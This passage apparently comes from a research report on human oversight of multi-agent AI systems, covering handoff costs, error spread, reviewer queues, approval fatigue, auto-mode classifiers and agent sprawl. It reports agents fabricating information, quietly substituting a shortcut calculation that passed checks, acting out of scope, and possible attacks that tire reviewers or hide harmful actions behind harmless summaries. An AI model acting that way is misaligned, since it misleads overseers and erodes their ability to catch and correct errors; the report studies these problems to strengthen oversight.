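- *g* is the cost of a step, defined as −log(1 − the probability that the step fails). For small probabilities, it is almost the same as the probability itself. The logarithm allows costs to be added up over a task in which every step has to succeed.
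- *a*ₜ, the attention tax, is how much higher *g* is at step *t* for an agent carrying the whole record than for a fresh one.
- *h*, the handoff tax, is the cost of whatever the summary loses or distorts.

If a fresh agent takes over after every step, there are *L* − 1 handoffs. Dividing the task helps when the attention tax avoided is larger than the total handoff tax:

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*

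If a longer record doesn't cause more mistakes, the left side is never positive and a single agent is at least as good for tasks of any length. If *g* rises steadily by *λ* for every token in the record, the condition becomes:

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300, *λ* is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. With these values, dividing the work is worthwhile from 22 transactions onwards. If handoffs are worse and *h* is 0.05, it is worthwhile only from 52. Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), which is between four and five with the first set of values.

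They then tested the theory on real ledger tasks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its record was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. From this curve and separate measurements of the handoff tax, they predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would begin to outperform the single agent at a length of about ten. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, counting a run as successful if every transaction other than percentage fees was right and every handoff preserved the balance.

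| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions were good, but the chain was expected to win at all three lengths, so nobody has yet checked whether the single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The measured handoff tax was also so uncertain that it could have been zero, and Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis only after finishing the runs.

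The theory suggests that the benefit comes from short records rather than from having more agents. A single agent that periodically wrote itself a summary and started over would incur the same taxes. The theory also has no term for human reviewers. The chain clearly did better on 100 transactions, but it still got 89 of 100 ledgers wrong, and a reviewer looking for the mistake would have to search 20 agents and 19 handoffs.

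### Errors that cross handoffs

Any handoff can introduce an error, as when the chatbot left the departure airport out of its message to the booking agent. But handoffs seem to cause fewer failures than one might expect. The first error came from coordination, such as a bad handoff, in only 8 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. In 40, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25, an agent made something up.

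The bigger problem is that handoffs spread errors. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The second agent's work can then look reasonable to a reviewer because it follows from what the agent was told. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those, no agent acted on that evidence.

This makes failures hard to diagnose from their symptoms. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an influential 2025 paper by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents and failed verification. Wang and colleagues applied these labels to their 95 runs and found "incorrect verification" in 44. Of these, 16 had started with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, and the rest with a misread observation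 or a defective brief. A reviewer who knows only that the checking agent failed therefore still has to work out where the error started.

### Safe agents can make an unsafe system

Agents can also cause harm together even when each one meets its own standards. Suppose a company lets its refund agent pay back up to $100 per complaint and its loyalty agent grant up to $100 in credit. Each agent passes its tests and stays within its limit. A customer who complains about a $100 order can still receive $200, because neither agent has information about what the other has done. Reid and colleagues treat such failures as a distinct class of risk because they arise from the interaction between agents, not from any one agent.

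Testing agents individually can't rule out problems that arise when they interact, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Fifty agents require 50 individual tests, but they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A central coordinator reduces the number of messages, but agents can still interact through a shared customer account or database.

Dividing agents among reviewers creates another gap, because many pairs of agents have no single reviewer who watches both. At the hypothetical company with 50 agents and five reviewers, each reviewer watches ten agents, which form 45 pairs. Together, the reviewers cover 225 pairs, and the remaining 1,000 are each split between two reviewers. If all the agents could affect each other, most of their interactions would be between agents watched by different reviewers.

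### Why separate or narrow agents may be easier to oversee

Most of these costs disappear if agents don't depend on each other. Since most companies still run their agents separately, coordination is probably a smaller problem for them than the volume of work to check. The poor results of Kim and colleagues' independent agents aren't evidence against this arrangement, because those agents were all attempting the same task.

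Dividing a task among narrow agents can also make the result much more accurate. Anchan and Sen describe tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a system had to track investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts split the work so that, for each investor, one agent extracted the relevant figures and another did the calculations, with ordinary software controlling the order. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the cost rose only 16%. Six systems that automatically divided the work gained at most 6.6 points. The weaker GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the experts' design, presumably because it failed at the small steps too.

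A reviewer would probably also find the experts' system easier to check. Comparing an extracted price with a table takes seconds and has a clear right answer, while finding the same mistake in one long analysis could take an hour. Narrow agents are also easier to restrict, since an agent that only extracts prices has no need to send emails or make payments. These experiments didn't measure how well people caught errors, so the advantage in checking is plausible but unproven.

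Handoffs can be good places to check agents' work, provided they carry everything that matters. Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a million-step disk-moving puzzle without an error. Each agent made a single move, several agents voted on it, and the next agent received the exact position of every disk. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of losing something important at each handoff would almost certainly have ruined the run. Few business tasks have a state that can be written down so completely, and a prose summary of a customer's complaint will usually leave something out.

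A company can also assign related agents to the same reviewer. If the hypothetical company's 50 agents formed five teams of ten that shared nothing with each other, and each reviewer took one team, nobody would need to monitor the 1,000 pairs of agents that have different reviewers. Each reviewer would still have to watch ten agents and up to 45 interacting pairs among them.

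## What happens to human review when volume rises

A reviewer who watches ten agents can't study everything they do, so a company may tell its agents to ask for approval before certain actions. As the company adds agents, the queue of requests grows and reviewers spend less time on each one. Approving then becomes a habit, and eventually somebody changes a setting so that the agents stop asking. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight saturation can be well under way before any failure gets through. There is good evidence that people miss many of the errors in agents' work, but weaker evidence that rising volume is the reason.

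### Why the queue grows so suddenly

At the hypothetical company, a careful review takes eight minutes, so one reviewer can complete 60 a day. If the agents send this reviewer 48 requests a day at random times, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Queues still form, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and each one has to wait for those ahead of it.

Let *S* be the average review time, *u* the share of the day that the reviewer is busy, and *T* the average time from a request's arrival to the decision. Requests arrive at a rate of *u*/*S* and each stays for *T*, so a new request finds *uT*/*S* others ahead of it on average. If review times vary randomly (again with an exponential distribution), each of those takes another *S* on average, and so does the new request itself:

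*T* = *uT* + *S*, which gives *T* = *S*/(1 − *u*)

| Requests a day | Reviewer busy | Time to decision, in review times | Time to decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 50% | 2 | 16 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 | 40 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 | 80 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Going from 48 to 57 requests a day quadruples the time to a decision. At 60 requests, the backlog grows without limit. The exact numbers depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly eight minutes, the 5 and the 20 in the table would fall to 3 and 10.5, but the time to a decision would still rise steeply as the reviewer's free time ran out.

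The reviewer can shorten the queue by looking less carefully. At 57 requests a day, cutting each review from eight minutes to four reduces the average time to a decision from 160 minutes to less than eight. The queue statistics then look excellent, although every action gets half the scrutiny.

### How approval becomes a habit

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. Approval fatigue is one cause. Reid and colleagues describe another, automation bias, in which reviewers trust the agent's output so much that they stop forming their own view. Routine approvals use up attention, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how much to escalate to a reviewer who tires.

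Some approval prompts also give the reviewer very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. A user who reads this prompt carefully learns hardly more than one who doesn't read it, so clicking "approve" without much thought is fairly reasonable. Extra reviewers wouldn't help, because they would see the same command.

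*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. It also cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors had this problem long before AI agents, because medical record software interrupts them with drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) tested two explanations for why doctors ignore so many of these alerts. One is overload, in which doctors have too much to process at once. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as doctors get used to it.

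In three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during the same patient visit. If that effect compounds, three additional reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. These repeats made up about a third of reminders and a quarter of drug alerts.

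Clinicians with more patients and more visits were no less likely to accept alerts, and newly introduced reminders didn't become less effective over time. These findings support overload rather than desensitization as the explanation, and they suggest that clutter within a task harms review more than a heavy workload does. If the same is true of people reviewing agents, a company should worry less about the total number of approvals per reviewer and more about the number of prompts per task, especially repeated ones.

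The comparison is loose, though. The study was observational and measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they were right to accept them. A doctor who dismisses a useless reminder for the fourth time is using good judgment. Also, the easy response for a busy doctor is to dismiss the alert, while for a busy user of a coding agent it is to approve the request.

### Settings that remove the question

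Users who tire of permission prompts can usually turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions the coding agent uses to run programs and change files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any code in Python or another general-purpose language, which in practice permits almost any action.

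*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of problems with AI agents. Human review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In those cases, the user was no longer reviewing the agent's actions when the problem occurred. Because the paper covers only problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

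Some proposed tools would learn from a user's past approvals which questions to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of trust. A tool that treated those approvals as trust would stop asking the questions that a tired user had stopped reading, including the few that mattered.

In August 2026, Anthropic removed most requests for human approval from new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans by starting them in "auto mode". In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users who prefer to approve each action can switch back.

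### What happened when testers saw a dangerous command

Anthropic supported this change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them.

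The published counts are consistent with each other and allow a fuller comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

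The 13.6% may not be the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, because the testers had no real files or customers to lose. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. The classifier's 89% is also hard to judge without the share of safe commands it wrongly blocked, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

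Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group or explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

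Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Most of the misses must have had another cause, such as prompts that are hard to understand, low stakes, or the expectation that the agent's commands are safe.

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 142 of 238 such actions, or 60%. When a model reviewed each action, it blocked about 54%, so the large advantage of automated review in Anthropic's test didn't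 appear here.

The most obvious difference is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Real agents probably make serious mistakes much less often than the agent in Yan's experiment, so reviewing them is more like Anthropic's experiment. Better agents would give reviewers even less reason to keep looking, because each review would be less likely to find a problem.

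Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. A third group set rules in advance, such as never allowing the agent to delete anything. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. People mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved when asked. Of the 148 bad actions that went through, a person had approved 133. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers become strict once they have less to review, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless, because the conditions differed in several ways.

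### Confident reviewers who miss errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who were not under a heavy load. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a hidden defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

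Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In the first round of tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4.30 out of 5 on average when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

Most of them did make an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of the checks couldn't have revealed the defect:

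- In 40 cases, the participant examined a risk related to the task's requirements, instead of just rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 35 of those, the check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognized what the evidence meant.
- In 26, the participant then fixed the defect. (Two more participants fixed theirs by other routes.)

In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect immediately, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might have revealed nothing. The number of checks a reviewer performs is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Programming skill also seemed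 to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that vigilance fades quickly. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, though, a single success is enough to make a reviewer less vigilant, and people reviewing a reliable agent would be less vigilant nearly all the time.

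Feedback may help. After participants saw how their first-round solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of this increase. Their confidence remained about as uninformative as before. The experiment shows that review can be poor even without a rise in volume, but it can't show how volume affects review because the researchers didn't vary the workload.

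### How developers check agents in practice

Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them Microsoft employees, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, working out a plan with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results.

The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to, perhaps because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result, which was harder than reviewing their own code because they hadn't written it. Asking the agent to correct a mistake created more work, since it might also change other parts of the code and the developer had to check everything again. A single agent can therefore fill a reviewer's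 queue by repeatedly revising the same work.

To cope, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature written in Go after knowing the language for less than a month, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The researchers see such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were the kind that the second shortcut misses. The developers didn't use the shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of "serious" software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

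*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case in which checking the result wasn't enough. (Passi also worked on the interviews, so the two sources aren't independent.) Biologists asked an agent to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a group, then average those speeds. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the biologists found the problem only when they went through the agent's steps.

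Going through the steps takes a long time, however. In another of their examples, five agents had to find out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh argue that a person in this position supervises in name only. An approval prompt or a pause button is of little use to somebody who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it, although the organization may still hold that person responsible for the outcome.

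### Fatigue or good judgment?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and reviewers reject only dangerous ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous requests approves 99.2% of all requests, and one who catches 13.6% approves about 99.9%. The first catches almost six times as many dangerous requests, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a high approval rate is very weak evidence of fatigue.

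Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. This suggests that people haven't generally stopped paying attention and will engage with a question that is worth answering. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes up once per task and affects everything that follows. But many of these rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Approving a good plan also doesn't help if the agent departs from it.

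In the February 2026 usage study, experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns. This allows a more optimistic reading of automatic approval, since it could mean that these users were actively monitoring the agent. But Anthropic gives other possible explanations in a footnote: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The experienced group is also unusual, since its members had completed about 750 sessions within five months of signing up.

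The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt the agent in fewer than 10% of turns. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Among users in general, only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent needs correcting.

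Anthropic analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that manual approval protects people less than it appears to, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

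Most likely, many experienced users have shifted their attention from individual commands to plans and results. This probably helps them catch ordinary coding mistakes, because a wrong approach is easier to recognize in a plan than in one of many commands. It protects much less against a single destructive command in the middle of a long run, which may do its damage before anyone can interrupt.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often as signs of fatigue increase. This is easy to do, but the rate of disagreement also falls when the agent improves. An organization can distinguish fatigue from good judgment by comparing the share of known errors that the same reviewers stop in time on days with few requests and on days with many. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar test, which compares what reviewers catch under their normal load with what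 turns up when there is enough time for the review.

An error should count as stopped whether the reviewer rejected a prompt, changed a plan or interrupted the agent. If reviewers stop fewer errors on busy days than on quiet ones, volume is degrading their work. If they stop most errors on both, a 97% approval rate is not a concern. If they stop few on either, as the testers who had seen few prompts did, hiring more reviewers to shorten the queue won't help much. Neither study can distinguish between these possibilities, because Anthropic's experiment tested each person with only one dangerous command and *Looks Fine to Me* gave everyone the same amount of work.

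## Scattered tools and unknown agents

The people in these experiments each reviewed one agent, with its work in front of them. In a company, the work may be spread across several programs, and some agents may not be on anyone's list. The common name for this is agent sprawl, the spread of agents across teams and platforms without a complete inventory, clear owners or common rules.

### How sprawl forms

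Sprawl usually builds up as teams adopt agents separately. A support team buys one agent platform, developers install the coding agents they like, and somebody in sales switches on an agent that came with the customer database. Each team then has its own accounts, logs and approval rules. Each choice may be sensible, but none requires anyone to add the new agent to a central list.

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists plugins and quick internal scripts as other ways agents arrive unnoticed. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) is based on a January 2026 survey in which unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). Employees also build many useful agents in those places,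 so a company can't simply shut those places down.

Some of the variety in tools is deliberate. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 companies by the news site VentureBeat. The median company uses three orchestration platforms (programs for building and coordinating agents), and 15% use just one. About two-thirds plan to change platforms within a year, which could leave old agents and logs behind.

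Nobody knows how many agents a typical company has, partly because people count different things. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the research firm Gartner's forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will go from 15 agents in 2025 to over 150,000 in 2028. But according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike, citing outside research it didn't identify, already puts the ratio at about 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, a company with 10,000 employees would have 900,000 agents today, about six times Gartner's forecast for 2028. The two firms are almost certainly counting different things. For example, one might count a coding assistant once, while the other counts every copy on every laptop.

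Sprawl can weaken oversight by making reviewers switch between tools, by splitting the record of what happened, and by leaving agents without an owner. These problems need different remedies, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

### Switching between tools

The best measurements of switching between tools come from ordinary office software. For *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications*, Murty, Dadlani and Das (2022) logged the computer use of 137 employees at three large companies for up to five weeks. The average employee switched between applications or websites nearly 1,200 times a day and took a little over two seconds to reorient after each switch. That adds up to just under four hours a week, or about 9% of working time. At one consumer goods company, each person involved in a single supply-chain transaction switched about 350 times between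 22 applications and websites.

These are logs of what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. However, they measure lost time, not missed errors, and two of the three researchers work for Soroco, which makes the software that collected the data.

The lost time would be a fairly small problem for oversight. If the hypothetical company's five reviewers lost 9% of their day, they would complete 273 careful reviews instead of 300, and coverage would fall from 15% to just under 14%. Doubling the number of agents would reduce coverage far more. Switching could still matter a lot if it makes people lose track of what they were checking, as happened to the developer who turned to a second window and forgot what they had asked the agent in the first. The logs can't show how often that happens.

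### Are three AI tools the limit?

A survey by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is the most widely reported evidence on AI tools in particular. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which appeared in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, covers 1,488 US workers at large companies. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether AI tools had increased their productivity. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average scores:

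| AI tools used at the same time | Agreement that AI raised productivity |
|---|---:|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four or more | 3.7 |

People with four or more tools had a productivity score of 3.7, which is well above the score for one tool and almost the same as the score for two. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" in this group, which is too strong. Rogelberg also reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

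The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show that extra tools or extra oversight caused any of this. It compared people using three tools with different people using four. Some may have tried a fourth tool because the first three weren't helping, in which case low productivity led to more tools. A demanding job can also bring both more AI to oversee and more fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the workers most at risk were early adopters, and the study was done partly because BCG had seen the problem in people known as high performers. Such people may have had more exhausting jobs to begin with.

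Self-reports add another problem, since someone who fills in the questionnaire after a bad week may give worse answers about everything. The question about "brain fry" also required people to judge the cause of their own tiredness. It asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue *resulting from* excessive use or oversight of AI, and 14% of AI users said yes. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that these people also described making 39% more major errors, but nobody checked their work. The article adds that BCG itself sells advice on AI projects.

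An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people two, three or four tools for the same work and counting the errors they miss. Until someone runs one, the peak at three tools is interesting but a poor basis for a rule. One tool can run many agents, so the peak also isn't a limit on agents per person.

### Gaps between records

When tools are scattered, even a reviewer with plenty of time can also miss an error. Suppose the refund agent and the loyalty agent, which together gave a customer $200 for a $100 order, run on different platforms. The support platform logs a permitted $100 refund, and the marketing platform logs a permitted $100 credit. Neither entry looks wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to compare the two logs to find the mistake. This is harder if one log identifies the customer by ticket number and the other by email address.

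Many companies seem to have trouble assembling such records. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA, just over 46% said they couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The figure doesn't show that scattered tools are the reason, since a single platform can also keep bad logs.

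Security teams had a similar problem before agents. In a survey of more than 3,400 security and IT professionals by the Ponemon Institute, respondents estimated that their organizations used more than 45 security tools on average and had to coordinate about 19 of them for each incident. IBM's *Security Response Planning on the Rise, But Containing Attacks Remains an Issue* (2020) compares how organizations with more than 50 tools rated themselves with how the others did:

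| Self-rating out of 10 | More than 50 tools | Fewer tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ability to detect an attack | 5.83 | 6.66 |
| Ability to respond to an attack | 5.95 | 6.72 |

IBM describes these gaps as 8% and 7%, apparently meaning shares of the ten-point scale. They are about 12% and 11% of the scores for the organizations with fewer tools.

These are opinions about performance, and no one tested whether the organizations with more tools detected fewer attacks. A team with many tools may rate itself lower because it learns about more of the attacks it missed. IBM, which paid for the survey, sells integrated security products and recommends "interoperable" platforms as the solution.

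Organization size is another possible explanation. Murty and colleagues note that large organizations can have thousands of applications, while smaller ones have tens or hundreds. Large organizations probably also have more incidents, because they have more people, systems and data that can be affected. The number of tools and the number of incidents would then be correlated even if the tools did no harm. Comparing organizations of the same size would remove much of this problem.

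### Agents without an owner

An agent's owner is the person who receives warnings about it and can decide to stop it. If an agent has no owner, a reviewer who notices something odd has nobody to ask whether the agent is malfunctioning or doing what somebody set it up to do.

Responsibility for agents is often unclear even when everybody knows they exist. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 38% said their organization hadn't clearly defined who is responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. Splunk's Mark Woods says that when everyone shares the job of observing agents, nobody takes responsibility for it.

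*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) found a similar division of responsibility among 228 IT and security professionals. Asked who decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28% named the security team, 21% the developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% said there was no clear owner, but 63% agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently, so two teams could each believe the other is responsible for an agent.

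Agents can also lose their owner when a project ends or an employee leaves. In the EMA survey that Mascellino reports, companies had paused or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots. EMA found that many of these agents had received login credentials and access to live systems but had never been cleaned up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of organizations clearly document their agents' purpose, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring them. A forgotten agent might do nothing for months and then act on an outdated instruction.

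### What the surveys of agents measure

Sprawl appears to be common, but surveys differ widely on how much control companies seem to have lost. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports on a survey by Rubrik, which sells data recovery software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) presents a survey the group ran in late 2025 for Zenity, an agent security company. The table compares these two surveys with the others.

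| Source | Who answered | Who paid or ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, which sells agent discovery | 68% claim high visibility; 65% had an agent incident in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity, which sells agent security | 47% had an agent incident in the past year |
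| Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence, a security company | 47% lack a reliable agent inventory; 65% had agents act out of scope |
| IDM | Over 1,600 IT and security leaders | Rubrik | 23% claim full visibility |
| Palmer | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Splunk | 38% lack clear responsibility for monitoring AI |
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte, which sells consulting | 21% claim mature governance of agents |
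| Plumb | 107 companies | VentureBeat, a news site | 21% can't stop an agent's spending in real time |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. It is easier to claim "high" visibility than "full" visibility, which may explain much of the gap between 68% and 23%. Deloitte's "mature" governance is a higher standard still, so a company could have a complete list of its agents and still answer no.

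The two 65% figures also measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about security incidents involving agents, and every respondent who had one reported some business impact. EMA asked about agents acting outside their intended scope. Its 65% seems to combine the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the 35.6% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. So in more than half of EMA's cases, somebody noticed the problem in time, which is arguably oversight working.

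The Cloud Security Alliance presents the 68% of respondents who claimed high visibility as a sign of misplaced confidence. If all the respondents answered both questions, the 68% who claimed high visibility and the 65% who had an incident must overlap by at least 33% of respondents. But seeing an agent doesn't guarantee that a company can prevent its mistakes. A company with better visibility will also notice more incidents, while one with no monitoring could honestly report none.

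The more troubling contrast is with the 82% of respondents who had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The survey's figure for those who had done so more than once is 41%, which could mean 41% of this group or 41% of all respondents, which would be half the group. By the same arithmetic, at least half of all respondents claimed high visibility and had also found an unknown agent. Even this could be innocent, because a company that searches for unknown agents will find some, add them to its list and justifiably feel that its visibility has improved. According to the press release's title, 82% of companies *have* unknown agents, but respondents reported whether they had *found* any.

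Token Security and Zenity paid for the surveys, helped write the questions and sell products for the problems the surveys found. Their interests affect which questions people get asked, though the answers may still be true. Splunk also has something to sell, yet 86% of its respondents said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster, and only 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve. Agents can therefore give people more to oversee while helping them with other monitoring.

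Many companies, quite possibly most, have probably had agents that their security staff didn't know about. The surveys are much weaker evidence about how much harm results, and they don't show that companies with more platforms have more incidents.

### A registry with expiry dates

The obvious remedy for unknown agents is a registry. For oversight, each entry needs at least:

- an owner, who is a named person and not just a department
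- a purpose, so that a reviewer can recognize an action that has nothing to do with it
- permissions, meaning the systems that the agent can read or change
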